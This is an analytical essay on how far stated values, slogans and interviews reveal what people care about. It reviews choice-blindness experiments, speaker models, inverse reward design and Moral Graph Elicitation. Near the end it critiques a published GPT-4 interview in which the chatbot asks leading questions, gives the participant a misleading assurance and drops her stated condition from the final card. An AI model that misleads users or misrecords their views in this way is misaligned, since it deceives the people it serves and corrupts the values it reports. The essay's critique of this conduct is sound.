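The same group tried a similar trick during the 2010 Swedish election. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered the survey answers of 113 voters so that their overall profile favoured the coalition they opposed. The voters corrected only 22% of the altered answers they had to explain, and 92% of them accepted a summary score that put them in the other camp. Their stated voting intention then moved by an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale towards the false profile, compared with 2 points in a control group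 whose answers were not altered. One in ten switched sides completely. Among those who held firm, about half said they were ignoring the score because of their ideological identity or how they had voted before. Party loyalty, which can distort what people profess, also helped these voters resist a false account of their own views.

Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, asked 140 people in Sweden to mark their views on 12 policies along a 100-point scale on a tablet. The tablet then moved two of each person's answers to the other side of the midpoint. Half of the participants only had to confirm their answers, while the others also had to explain them. Participants left 52% of the altered answers uncorrected, although the screen had a button for changing them.

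When participants filled in a paper survey a few minutes later, they gave responses on the opposite side of the scale from their original view for 73% of the false answers they had accepted. A week later they did so for 41%, compared with about 12% of the unaltered answers. Explaining a false answer increased the shift. Relative to corrected answers, accepted ones moved about 26 points in the group that gave reasons and about 17 in the group that only confirmed them. A second experiment with 232 people replicated the main results. In that experiment, participants with better analytical skills corrected more of the false answers, but those who were politically involved did no better than anyone else.

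The main challenge to this research is that people may notice the swap and keep quiet. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, showed 41 people pairs of photographs, asked them to pick the more beautiful one, and eight times presented the rejected one as their choice. Participants pointed out 56% of the swaps during the task. When the researchers explained the trick afterwards and asked which pictures had been wrong, participants identified most of those they had let pass. Ten participants had never mentioned a swap during the task, and nine of them said they had thought it was part of the experiment. Pupil measurements also suggest that participants noticed swaps they did not report, since their pupils widened at these as well as at the reported ones.

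That should lower confidence in the claim that people are blind to their own views, but it doesn't remove the problem. Silent noticing was much less common in a second experiment with 23 people and photographs of faces, where participants later identified only 29% of the swaps they had let pass. Neither experiment involved moral or political opinions. People who were only being polite would also have little reason to give changed answers on a paper form a week later.

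The effect on votes looks less dependable. *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, run in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions. Its participants were also less confident in altered answers than in their real ones, even when they had not noticed the alteration. If that holds elsewhere, asking people how sure they are could help catch mistakes they would not have pointed out.

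### What value questionnaires get right

The same Swedish data also contain good evidence that people's stated views can be stable. When nobody had altered an answer, participants restated it accurately minutes later, and after a week it had drifted by only a couple of points on average. Nearly nine in ten of those answers stayed on the same side of the scale. Asking people to explain their real answers did not make the answers less stable. This differs from Maio and Olson's finding, perhaps because people have heard more arguments about school policy than about why equality matters.

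Evidence over longer periods conflicts on whether values or party identity has more influence. PoliSciData's *Core Values Shape Partisanship More Than Party Loyalty, Study Finds* summarises an analysis of a British survey that followed the same people from 1991 to 2007. Their values on equality and government intervention were more stable than their party identity, and shaped it far more than it shaped them. But *Party Identification and Core Political Values* (2005) found that among American voters party identity was more stable and had the stronger influence. PoliSciData's *Values Shape Voter Policy Views as Much as Party Labels* summarises later American work, using six surveys between 1992 and 2020 that tracked changes within individual voters, and gives the two roughly equal weight. The direction of influence may well depend on the country, the period and the values measured.

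Stated values predict other attitudes. This is better evidence that people hold them as core values than stability alone, because a person can repeat a slogan for twenty years. Hanel and colleagues report that people who value universalism consistently have warmer attitudes to immigrants, and that people who value conformity, tradition and security have cooler ones. A meta-analysis found that people who value material possessions tend to care less about the environment. In experiments, changing one of Schwartz's values also moves its neighbours on the circle in the same direction and its opposites the other way, which would be unlikely if people were answering at random.

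Values predict attitudes better under some conditions than others. In one of Maio and Olson's earlier studies, values predicted attitudes to a social event only among people whose attitude to it expressed their values. The link also tends to be stronger in countries where people follow social norms less closely, presumably because they are freer to act on their own views. Much of the evidence on behaviour comes from what people say they do. Hanel and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the whole path from values through attitudes to directly observed behaviour.

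Stated values predict a single act less well than they predict many related acts added together. In the interview, Maio gives the example of people who say they value protecting the environment. That value often has little or no correlation with one specific act, such as buying low-energy light bulbs, but a correlation appears when researchers add up many relevant acts, such as driving less, using less energy and turning off lights. Any one purchase also depends on price, habit and what the shop has in stock, and people in different countries link the same value to different acts.

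### Errors a learning system could make

Strong agreement with equality reveals little about what a particular person would give up for it, because most people agree with it and a two-page essay may be enough to weaken their agreement. A system that took statements at face value would still treat that agreement as a firm priority. A system that asked for reasons might instead dismiss the value because the person couldn't explain it, or record a revised answer that is less accurate than the original. It could make the person's answer more stable by offering supporting arguments, as Maio and Olson did, but then it would be recording its own arguments as the person's reasons.

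When people use values to justify a position, a system that takes them literally would apply those values too widely. If a woman says she supports abortion because of freedom, the system may conclude that freedom is her top priority and apply it to gun laws or vaccination, where she may not think freedom is the main issue. Asking her to say more could just produce better rhetoric. The students in the pay study revealed their priorities through the wages they recommended, so it would be better for an interviewer to ask for a few decisions before explanations.

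Because of party cues, a system that takes statements literally could build two different profiles of the same person, one from comments under a politician's speech and one from a neutral questionnaire. An interviewing system could ask whether party loyalty had affected the person's answer, but Cohen's participants denied that it had affected theirs, probably sincerely. The system would learn more by describing the case in detail without mentioning a party. Telling the person to think carefully would probably help less.

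Choice blindness is a greater danger for an interviewing system, which asks for reasons. If a literal system records Nadia's view incorrectly and shows her its summary, she may approve it without noticing the mistake. If an interviewing system makes the same mistake and then asks why she holds that view, she may come to adopt it, as happened to the Swedish participants who had to explain false answers. Quoting her own words back to her would help, as would asking the question again a week later without showing her the earlier record.

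Even a correctly recorded value is a poor guide to a single purchase. If Nadia cares about the environment but buys an ordinary light bulb, she may just have needed a bulb. A system that takes her stated value literally might classify her as insincere, and one that interviews her might press her for a reason and get one she made up on the spot.

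## What can a listener infer from a slogan?

A listener who hears "Buy local" has to work backwards from the words to whatever made the speaker say them. A value may be behind them, but people also cite values to defend positions they already hold, and repeat phrases to fit in. The listener therefore has two things to find out: what the speaker values and why they are speaking. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on evidence, can deal with both at once:

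P(value, motive | words) ∝ P(words | value, motive) × P(value, motive)

The last term is what the listener believed before hearing anything. The middle term is how likely someone with that value and motive is to say those words. The listener multiplies the two for every combination of value and motive, then rescales the results so they add up to 1. Words are evidence for a value only if people who hold it are more likely to say them than people who don't.

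### How speakers choose their words

The middle term requires a model of how people decide what to say. The most common one is the rational speech act model, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012. In *Sociolinguistic Interaction and Identity Construction* (2017), the linguist Heather Burnett explains it with an example in which there are three cookies and someone says "Mary ate some of the cookies". This is literally true if she ate one, two or all three, so a listener who went only by the literal meaning would give each possibility a probability of one third.

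In the model, a message's score is the natural logarithm of the probability that the literal listener would give to the truth after hearing it. If the speaker knows that Mary ate all three cookies, "some" scores ln(1/3), or about −1.1, and "all" scores ln(1), which is 0. Speakers choose a message with probability proportional to exp(α × score), so a higher α makes them choose the highest-scoring message more often. With α at 4, this speaker says "all" 99% of the time. A listener who knows this and hears "some" will conclude that Mary almost certainly left at least one cookie.

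By the same reasoning, "Buy local" is a strange thing to say. Suppose a speaker who cares about livelihoods could say "Keep our farmers in business", and one who cares about pollution could say "Cut food miles". "Buy local" fits both values, so a literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 0.5. It therefore scores ln(0.5), or about −0.69, while the more specific phrase scores 0. If α is 3.17 (chosen to give round numbers), a speaker who only wanted to inform the listener would say "Buy local" one time in ten.

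Someone who does use the slogan may just be saving effort. The version of the model in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment* (2025) subtracts a penalty from each message's score, and a penalty of 0.69 for the specific phrase would make the speaker equally likely to choose it or the slogan. The inference also depends on what else the speaker could have said, since someone who has never heard of food miles can't be avoiding the phrase. *Social Meaning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about approximate numbers, which can make a speaker look better or worse depending on the alternatives and on what the speaker probably knew.

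### Adding a social payoff

The speaker may also gain something socially from the slogan. Burnett's social meaning games apply the same model to identity. The speaker wants the listener to recognise a persona, which is a set of traits such as competent, casual and masculine. The speaker scores each way of speaking by the logarithm of the probability that the listener will assign to that persona after hearing it.

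Burnett tests this on Gratton's interviews with Flynn, a non-binary person assigned female at birth. Flynn said "workin'" rather than "working" about 80% of the time in a public coffee shop, where they expected strangers to see them as feminine, and about 56% of the time in a queer-friendly setting. Burnett assumes that "workin'" rules out a competent and delicate persona, while "working" rules out an incompetent and casual one. The persona Flynn wants then has a probability of 0.143 after "workin'" and 0.125 after "working". With α at 10, this small difference makes the model predict "workin'" 79% of the time in the coffee shop. The model predicts 50% in the queer-friendly setting.

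Burnett chose α to fit the data, so the close match in the coffee shop is weak evidence. But no value of α would have produced that match if "working" signalled only competence and "workin'" only incompetence, because the model would then predict that Flynn always says "working".

Speakers in Burnett's model gain only by being recognised. Henderson and McCready (2020), in *Social Meaning in Repeated Interactions*, add how much the speaker and listener like the persona, as well as the ordinary information that the words convey. In simplified form:

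utility of a phrase = γ × information conveyed + δ × social payoff

The weights γ and δ set how much each part matters. Henderson and McCready developed the model to explain dogwhistles, phrases that signal a political stance to those who know the code and sound harmless to everyone else. There is some evidence that people balance the two parts. *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models* (2025) describes research in which people who wanted to be both informative and kind spoke more indirectly about something bad, which partly served both goals.

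Suppose members of a local-food group get a social payoff of 1.13 from saying "Buy local" and nobody else gets any. With both weights at 1 and α still at 3.17, members say the slogan with probability 0.8, and other people still say it with probability 0.1.

### What "Buy local" reveals

Suppose the listener starts with a probability of 0.5 that the speaker cares about livelihoods and 0.5 that they care about pollution. The listener also thinks there is a 0.3 chance that the speaker belongs to the group, whichever value they hold. The overall probability of hearing the slogan is

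0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31

Members account for 0.24 of this, so the probability that the speaker is a member rises from 0.3 to 0.24 / 0.31, or about 0.77. The listener learns nothing about the speaker's reasons. The probability of each value stays at 0.5, because someone who cares about livelihoods is just as likely to say the slogan as someone who cares about pollution.

This depends on membership being independent of the value. If seven in ten members cared about pollution, while the population was still evenly split, hearing the slogan would raise the probability that the speaker cares about pollution to about 0.64. But this inference relies entirely on what the listener believes about the group, and such beliefs are often wrong, as Kristiansen found when she asked people to guess their rivals' values. In a study by Levon that Burnett discusses, listeners with traditional views about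 men thought British men speaking at a raised pitch sounded less masculine, while other listeners did not.

To learn more about the value itself, the listener can ask whether the speaker would still buy local if the local crop polluted more. Suppose that people who care about livelihoods say yes with probability 0.9, and people who care about pollution say yes with probability 0.2. After a yes, the probability of livelihoods is

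(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 0.82

After a no, it falls to about 0.11. One question about a case where the two values conflict has done what the slogan couldn't.

But if loyalty makes everyone say yes, both probabilities are 1 and the probability of livelihoods stays at 0.5. Asking again doesn't help, because the same loyalty produces the same answer. In a more realistic case, group members always say yes out of loyalty and everyone else answers freely. The slogan has already raised the probability of membership to 0.77, so a yes raises the probability of livelihoods only to about 0.54. A no still lowers it to 0.11, because only someone answering freely would say no.

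### Treating a stated goal as evidence

AI researchers have developed a similar approach for goals that people write down for machines. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. She writes a reward function with lawns and dirt paths in mind. The robot later comes across lava, which she never thought about, and it might drive into the lava if it takes her reward function literally.

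Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as evidence about what Alice wants. They assume that she is more likely to write a particular reward function if it leads to behaviour she would truly like in the setting she had in mind:

P(stated reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in that setting)

Here β is how good the robot assumes Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot uses Bayes' rule to work back to the true reward. The setting Alice imagined had no lava, so a reward function that penalises lava would have produced the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. The robot can't tell which she meant, so it chooses the route whose lowest score under any plausible reward function is highest. In simple simulations, this kept it off the lava. It did worse when it had to rely on a classifier that sometimes mistook lava for the target. It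 would also avoid unfamiliar things that Alice would like, such as a giant pot of gold, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect robots will need to ask follow-up questions.

Someone who says "Buy local" at a summer market is probably thinking of that market, where all the values likely to be behind the slogan would lead to the same purchases. A system that used inverse reward design would treat all of those values as possible, and would be cautious about a local winter tomato from a heated greenhouse, where they might lead to different choices.

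The comparison has an important limit, because Alice is trying to get good behaviour out of her robot, whereas a person repeating a slogan may be talking to their friends. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) also assumes that the designer implicitly knows the true reward, but someone who says "Buy local" may never have worked out which reason is theirs. The original model treats the designer's errors as independent, while party cues push many people's statements in the same direction.

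### Learning rewards from ordinary language

*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a customer who says "I'd like the JetBlue flight". The flight is expensive, but the customer identified it by airline rather than price, which suggests that the airline mattered more. A system that looked only at the booking might conclude instead that the customer likes expensive flights. The paper's model assumes that people choose their words partly to get the right flight now and partly to describe what they like in general.

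To test this, the researchers paired crowdworkers in a booking game. One player had hidden preferences about features such as airline and price, and described which of three flights they wanted. The other player had to book that flight, and in later rounds could try to guess the right one without asking. The researchers collected 2,568 messages from 813 games. Their model was 12% more accurate, in relative terms, than models that treated the messages only as descriptions of flights.

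Every speaker in the game had a reason to be understood, because both players scored points for correct bookings. The test set was also the 91 games with the highest scores, in which the players had understood each other best. The result therefore shows that a system can learn preferences from people who are trying to communicate them, but not that it could learn them from slogans. A similar limit applies to *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), in which human teachers gave feedback in their own words. The study's three programs either estimated how positive the feedback was about each feature of the task or learned to predict the rewards directly, and all three learned successfully.

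A listener also has to judge how far ahead the speaker was thinking. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated an expert helping a beginner to pick mushrooms. An expert thinking only about the current patch often said which mushroom to pick, while one thinking about three or more patches always described what made a mushroom good or bad. When the beginner assumed the advice was meant for many patches but the expert had only one in mind, the beginner generalised too far and did worse than one who took the words literally. A beginner who inferred how far ahead the expert was thinking, together with the rewards, drew more cautious conclusions, which reduced this risk.

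"Buy local" is phrased as an instruction, but people often use it to describe a whole way of life. If a user says it while choosing carrots, a system that assumes the user also has future choices in mind may start applying it to plumbers and software. These results come only from simulations, so it remains an open question how well the model fits the advice people actually give.

Recent systems combine language with other evidence. *Masked IRL* (2025) learns rewards from demonstrations paired with instructions, because language alone is too ambiguous to specify exactly what someone wants. In *GIFT* (2026), a language model infers a person's intent from what they do. From demonstrations with a robot arm, for example, it inferred that the person wanted to pack art supplies, so it chose modelling clay it had not seen before. Inferring intent worked better on new objects than relying on their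 appearance.

Other systems use language models to turn a description into a reward. *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) has a model write extra reward code that reflects a user's preference about how to do a task. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026), a model uses a written description to judge which outcomes are better, and the system learns a reward from those judgements. In nearly all the settings tested, this learned reward matched the true reward better than a reward function the model wrote directly. But the researchers had based the descriptions on the true reward, so the descriptions already contained much of what the system had to learn.

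In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) built a kitchen robot that can ask questions. When someone says they want a quick Italian dinner and starts boiling water, the robot fetches pasta without asking. It asks whether they want red or white sauce only when the expected information from the answer justifies the interruption.

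The same rule can measure how informative the question about the polluting crop is. A listener who thinks two values are equally likely has one bit of uncertainty, as with a coin toss. If everyone answers freely, the question removes about 0.40 bits on average. If group members always say yes, it removes only about 0.06 bits, so a system that ignored loyalty would overestimate the question's usefulness by a factor of about seven.

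### Why behaviour doesn't settle what people value

All these methods assume something about how people get from what they want to what they do or say. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that an observer needs such an assumption. They divide a person into a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward into actions and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions, and any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, because a planner could ignore the reward and always produce that behaviour.

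A shopper who buys from the market stall every week may care about her neighbours and shop sensibly. She may also want nothing at all and go there by reflex, or want to ruin her neighbours but always choose the action that least serves that goal. All three explanations fit everything she does, so an observer can't choose between them by watching her for longer, even in new situations.

The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann measure by the length of the shortest computer program that could produce it. But reversing both the reward and the planner turns a program for the sensible neighbour into one for the incompetent enemy, and adds very little length. The explanation that the shopper acts by reflex is simpler still, because a realistic one would have to describe her biases in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security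 numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and an accurate planner would have to include the strength of that effect on her.

The claim about reversing the reward holds for any reasonable programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, though they give several arguments for this.

### Does this apply to speech?

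Asking the shopper what she values doesn't avoid the problem, because speaking is also a kind of behaviour. The same argument applies, with a rule for turning values into words in place of the planner. In the "Buy local" example, that rule was the assumption that people say yes with probability 0.9 if they care about livelihoods and 0.2 if they care about pollution. If people always gave the opposite of their honest answer, the same yes would lower the probability that she cares about livelihoods to 0.11 instead of raising it to 0.82.

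If a listener asks whether the speaker is being honest, the answer is another statement to interpret. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions, so a listener can't use self-assessment in place of an assumption about the speaker.

The best objection is that words have public meanings. A listener can learn what people mean by "truck" and "smoke" by comparing what they say with what is on the road, and this rules out a speaker who means the opposite of everything they say. But the listener can't check "I care about my neighbours" this way, because they would have to look at what the speaker does, and the same behaviour can fit many different values.

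A good record of honesty has the same limitation. Henderson and McCready measure a speaker's reliability as the share of true statements among those that someone has been able to check. Statements that nobody can check don't count, so a person with a perfect score could still be misleading others, or themselves, about what they value.

So Armstrong and Mindermann's result carries over to speech. A listener who makes ordinary assumptions can still learn from speech about cases the speaker has never faced. Those assumptions can almost always rule out the possibility that a neighbour is a perfectly incompetent enemy, but they need to allow for a loyal group member who always says yes, which is a realistic possibility.

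### Assumptions that make inference possible

In its examples, *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) assumes that the speaker knows the facts and speaks only to be useful to the listener. Both assumptions can fail for slogans, since the speaker may want approval and may not know their own reasons. But a listener can still draw inferences from a slogan under weaker assumptions.

One assumption is that people tend to choose words that serve their aims, whether to inform or to belong. This rules out speakers who always say the opposite of what would help them. Another assumption is that people use words such as "neighbours" and "pollution" with their public meanings when they talk about what they value.

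The listener also needs some idea of how many people answer freely. If half of them do and the rest always say yes, a yes to the question about the polluting crop raises the probability of livelihoods to about 0.61, compared with 0.82 if everyone answers freely. If the listener has no idea of the share, the probability after a yes could be almost anywhere between 0.5 and 0.82.

The most useful assumption may be that a person's values stay the same across audiences while the social rewards change. If so, a listener can compare what the speaker says in front of the group with what they say in private, and treat a difference as a sign of loyalty. This comparison would fail for someone who has sincerely adopted the group's view, as Cohen's participants may have done with their party's, because they would say the same thing in both settings.

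Armstrong and Mindermann note that people often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being irrational, so they must share assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. An AI system could copy these assumptions, but it would probably also copy people's mistakes. For example, Knobe found that people tend to see whatever they approve of in someone as that person's true self.

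## Can an interview recover the value behind a slogan?

A listener who hears only "Buy local" can't tell which value is behind it, but can ask the speaker. Market researchers and decision analysts developed ways to ask decades before chatbots could conduct interviews.

### Asking why something matters

*Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) describes an interview method for finding out why people buy things. The interviewer keeps asking "Why is that important to you?", and the answers move from a feature of the product, to what it does for the buyer, to a personal value. In a study of salty snacks, one woman began with flavoured chips. Their strong taste meant she ate less, which kept her from getting fat. That gave her a better figure, which mattered to her self-esteem.

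People often run out of reasons partway up the ladder. The interviewer can then ask about the last time they used the product, what they would do without it, how their habits have changed, or why their friends buy it. One person who drank wine coolers at parties didn't know why it was good to drink less alcohol with friends. When asked about the previous weekend, the person said they wanted to be part of the group and didn't want to look foolish and not be invited again.

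The same techniques may also lead people to invent a reason where there was none. Another drinker saw no benefit in the bubbles and no particular reason for liking them. The interviewer waited in silence until the drinker said that the bubbles made the drink refreshing. Two questions later, the drinker was describing it as a reward for finishing a chore, which Reynolds and Gutman recorded as the value of accomplishment. The silence may have given the drinker time to find a real motive or pushed them to invent one, and the finished ladder would look the same either way.

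The decision analyst Ralph Keeney uses a similar question to help people choose well. In *Value-Focused Thinking*, he separates fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves, from means objectives, which matter only because they help achieve something else. A company building an oil pipeline may want its workers to follow safety procedures because that improves construction, which prevents accidents, which saves lives. Only saving lives is a fundamental objective, so a company that scored its options on all four would count one concern several times. Keeney also treats slogans from mission statements, such as "customers are the boss", as clues to more specific values.

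An objective that sounds technical can hide several others. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking* gives the example of air pollution standards, which experts usually set in parts per million. If the experts asked the people affected what matters to them, they would hear about health, visibility and jobs.

One round of questions is seldom enough. *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives* (Bond, Carlson and Keeney, 2010) reports that people deciding for themselves often fail to name up to half of the objectives they later accept as important. Keeney adds that the missing objectives matter to them about as much as the named ones. An interviewer who stops at the first good answer could therefore record a real value and still have an incomplete picture of the person's values.

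### From a first message to a values card

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot do this kind of questioning. Their method, Moral Graph Elicitation, begins with an interview about one value. Participants then judge which of the collected values are wiser than others, and those judgements form a network called a moral graph.

In their trial, each participant chose one of three questions a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, the Christian girl asks for advice about abortion. In another, a parent asks how to make a ten-year-old behave when he plays on his computer instead of doing his homework. In the third, a user asks what weapons the rioters used in the January 6, 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Participants wrote what ChatGPT should consider in its answer, and GPT-4 then interviewed them about what they wrote.

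The interviewer looks for attentional policies, which Klingefjord and colleagues define as criteria a person pays attention to when making a choice. In a talk about the work, Klingefjord explained why a word like "honesty" isn't enough. One person being honest may notice whether the words feel right as they say them. Another may watch for ways the listener could take the words too strongly, and a third may check whether the evidence supports the claim. The method treats these as three values because they are three ways of acting.

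GPT-4 has four strategies for getting to this level of detail. It usually starts by asking what the person pays attention to when the value guides their choices. If they answer with a slogan or a rule, it can ask what good thing the rule is meant to protect. If that doesn't work, it can ask for a story about a time when they lived by the value. If they can't think of one, it can ask about someone they admire and what that person would notice.

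Suppose the shopper who says "Buy local" goes through this interview. She might say that the rule helps nearby growers stay in business, and remember buying bruised apples from a neighbour after a hailstorm. At the time she noticed that he was having a bad year, that his price barely covered his costs, and that his stall took cards. The interviewer should drop the detail about cards, because it only made the purchase easier. Klingefjord and colleagues keep the policies that connect a choice to something the person wants to honour or cherish, and that the person sees as part of living well.

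GPT-4 turns the remaining policies into a values card, with a title, a one-sentence summary and a short list of what to attend to. Klingefjord said in the talk that readers can ignore the title and summary because the value is in the list. An assistant following the shopper's list would buy coffee from the neighbour who roasts imported beans, a choice it could not derive from the slogan alone. The shopper can ask for changes to the card until she is satisfied.

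Before showing anyone a new card, the system checks whether an earlier participant's card could replace it. It searches for cards with similar policies and asks a language model whether any of them expresses the same value. Two cards should count as the same only if people following them would attend to exactly the same things. If the system finds a match, the participant sees the earlier card and says how well it fits. The researchers later asked participants about these replacements, and 95% said the shared card represented them well. The 500 participants ended up with 85 distinct cards, or about six people per card.

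Klingefjord and colleagues argue that attentional policies are harder to pick up from a speech than slogans are, because people learn what a value makes them notice only by acting on it regularly. This is a good reason to ask people what they notice as well as why they care. But asking works only if the details come from the person, because a language model can write a convincing list of what a loyal neighbour or a devout Christian pays attention to without interviewing either.

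### What the trial measured

The participants matched the US population in age, sex and political affiliation. The median participant took 15 minutes for the whole process, whereas Reynolds and Gutman describe 60 to 75 minutes as typical for a laddering interview. Even so, 97% of participants reached a values card, including people who began with statements like "Abortion is murder". This completion rate shows that almost anyone can finish the interview, but not how often the card was right, because GPT-4 determined when there was enough information to write one.

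Later work on AI interviewers shows that an interview can finish without reaching the right answer. In *LadderTeam*, Aithal, Kotz and Mitchell (2026) built a system that asks people for the reasons behind vague complaints about software. They tested it on scripted respondents, so they knew the right answers in advance. Of 216 interviews, 99.1% came to a natural end, but only 81.0% reached the right answer. In the failed interviews, the interviewer had typically accepted an answer from partway up the ladder as the final one. The rates could be quite different for interviews about moral values, but a high completion rate would not reveal the same mistake there either.

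In the trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. The Meaning Alignment Institute also reports that 71% said the process had clarified their thinking. These figures are evidence against the worry that people would find the interview alien or insulting. But we can't tell from them whether the interview uncovered a value the person already had or helped them form a new one, since both would probably feel like clarification.

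People who began with more ideological messages endorsed their values as readily as everyone else did. Klingefjord and colleagues had a language model rate how ideological each first message was, from 1 to 5, by looking for political slogans, strong judgements about other people's lives and attempts to persuade. They then compared the ratings with answers to the question "Did the values you submitted and voted for express what you care about?"

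But that question covered the values people had voted for as well as the ones they had submitted, so a participant could have said yes partly because they liked someone else's card. Nearly everyone was satisfied, which left little variation for ideology to explain. The ratings also describe how a message sounds, so a lifelong believer and a person copying their friends could write the same words and get the same score.

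The researchers also ran two comparison studies with 300 Americans each on pol.is, a website where people submit short comments and vote on one another's. One repeated the Collective Constitutional AI exercise. In the other, participants commented and voted on how ChatGPT should answer the Christian girl, with 25 opening messages from the interviews as the first comments. Participants in the interview process gave higher ratings than the pol.is participants on all the relevant questions, including whether their contributions captured what they cared about.

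The second study makes the comparison fairer, because both groups considered the same question. But the interviewed group also talked one-on-one with a chatbot, while the others voted on strangers' comments. People may just like being asked about their lives and listened to. To separate this effect from the benefit of values cards, the researchers could have had a chatbot interview a third group for just as long and then write an ordinary summary of their opinions.

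### "Only with fellow Christians"

Klingefjord and colleagues published the full interview that began with the abortion message their model rated most ideological. The participant wrote that the girl should do what Jesus would want, that life is sacred to God, that the baby feels pain and has a soul, and that abortion would be murder.

When the chatbot asked for a personal story, she quoted the commandment "Thou shalt not kill" and added that God never made an exception for babies. It asked again, this time for a hard decision in which her faith had guided her. She said that in college, when she was already a Christian, she had once thought she was pregnant and would have had an abortion because she was more concerned about herself. Her faith had since matured, and she was no longer pro-choice.

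This was the most revealing part of the interview, and a laddering interviewer would probably have asked more about it. When the chatbot asked what stood out, she said that she now thinks of how others would feel, that she had been scared and worried at the time, and that she had not fully considered the outcome. The chatbot summarized this as attending to her fear and worry, considering others, and reflecting on the full outcomes of her actions. It had turned her description of what went wrong into one of how she makes decisions. She didn't correct it, but said that these things would help if she remembered to look to the Bible.

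The chatbot then asked leading questions about whether consulting the Bible made her feel more confident in her decisions and more aligned with her values. She said yes and repeated both phrases. Next, it showed her a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The card listed feelings of loyalty and blessing, actions that fit the beliefs, the consequences of not adhering to them, and situations where they guide decisions.

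She had never mentioned loyalty or blessing. The card also left out the fear, the concern for others, the Bible and the unborn child. This may be because the system had matched her with a card from an earlier participant.

She first answered "Yes exactly", but only if the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist to follow their faith would violate her own. The chatbot replied that the card was specific to her and wouldn't guide ChatGPT's conversations with everyone. This was misleading at best, because the chatbot had opened the interview by asking how ChatGPT should answer questions like the girl's, and the Institute describes its goal as one model that works for people across ideologies and cultures. She still refused, so the chatbot asked whether the card was right for her own conversations with ChatGPT. She answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians".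 The chatbot thanked her and ended the interview, and the published card doesn't include her condition.

Klingefjord and colleagues consider this interview a success, saying it recovered what she attends to and made her contribution much less ideological. They have some grounds for this, since she moved from judging someone else's pregnancy to describing an experience of her own, and faith clearly guides her choices. "Religious Adherence" does name something she cares about, as long as it refers to her own adherence.

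However, the card doesn't express the value behind her first message. She believes in God and wanted the girl to obey him, while the card has ChatGPT help people follow whatever religion they have. These aims differ when the user is Muslim, as she pointed out herself, and they can differ even when the user is Christian. If the girl belongs to a church that permits abortion in her circumstances, the card would have ChatGPT help her act on that belief, but the participant would still call the abortion murder.

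So the card replaced her rule with a more tolerant one that she had rejected, and the chatbot got her agreement by asking about a smaller and smaller part of it. Mostly, the interview set this disagreement aside. It also missed a better candidate for a value. A card based on her story might have listed people the decision will affect, passages of scripture that steady the person deciding, and moments when fear makes that person think only of themselves. She might have accepted that card for a user of any faith, or said that it missed the point, because the commandment comes first.

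A question about a hard case could have helped to settle this. The chatbot might have described a girl who calmed down, thought about everyone involved, read her Bible and still decided to have an abortion. If the participant thought the girl had chosen well, the participant's value would be about how to make the decision. If the participant still thought the abortion was murder, the prohibition would be at least part of what she valued, as it can be for people whose rule has no further purpose.

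### Why people may accept a wrong card

Psychologists have known since 1949 that people readily accept vague, general descriptions of themselves as accurate. *The Power of Perception in Human-AI Interaction* (2024) applies this finding, known as the Barnum effect, to text written by AI. A values card that fits six people well may capture something they share, or it may be general enough to suit almost anyone.

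People accept favourable descriptions of themselves especially easily. In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024), 238 people played an investment game and then received made-up predictions about their future investing, supposedly based on AI, astrology or personality psychology. In the baseline group, favourable predictions from the supposed AI scored 5.1 out of 7 for validity, and unfavourable ones scored 1.2 points lower. Values cards are favourable almost by definition, since they list what a person considers part of living well. Someone who opposed a housing project mainly to protect the price of their home would probably prefer a card about caring for the neighbourhood.

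People don't accept everything, however. In *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), 20 people in their twenties chatted with a friendly AI for about a month. An AI then answered questions on each person's behalf in four ways, and participants rated the answers from 1 (not like me at all) to 6 (very much like me) without knowing how each had been produced. On questions that participants had written themselves, answers based on their own chats averaged 4.83, answers designed to express the opposite views averaged 2.27, and answers based on random values averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Agreement is therefore some evidence that a profile is accurate, but people also partly agree with random profiles.

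A fluent explanation can also change someone's mind about themselves. One participant had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 on a questionnaire. The AI predicted 2, because the subject had never come up in his chats. After reading its reasoning he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." Yun and colleagues treat this as a case of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. When participants compared unlabelled charts of their values, 15 of the 20 preferred the one based on their questionnaire answers to the one the AI had inferred.

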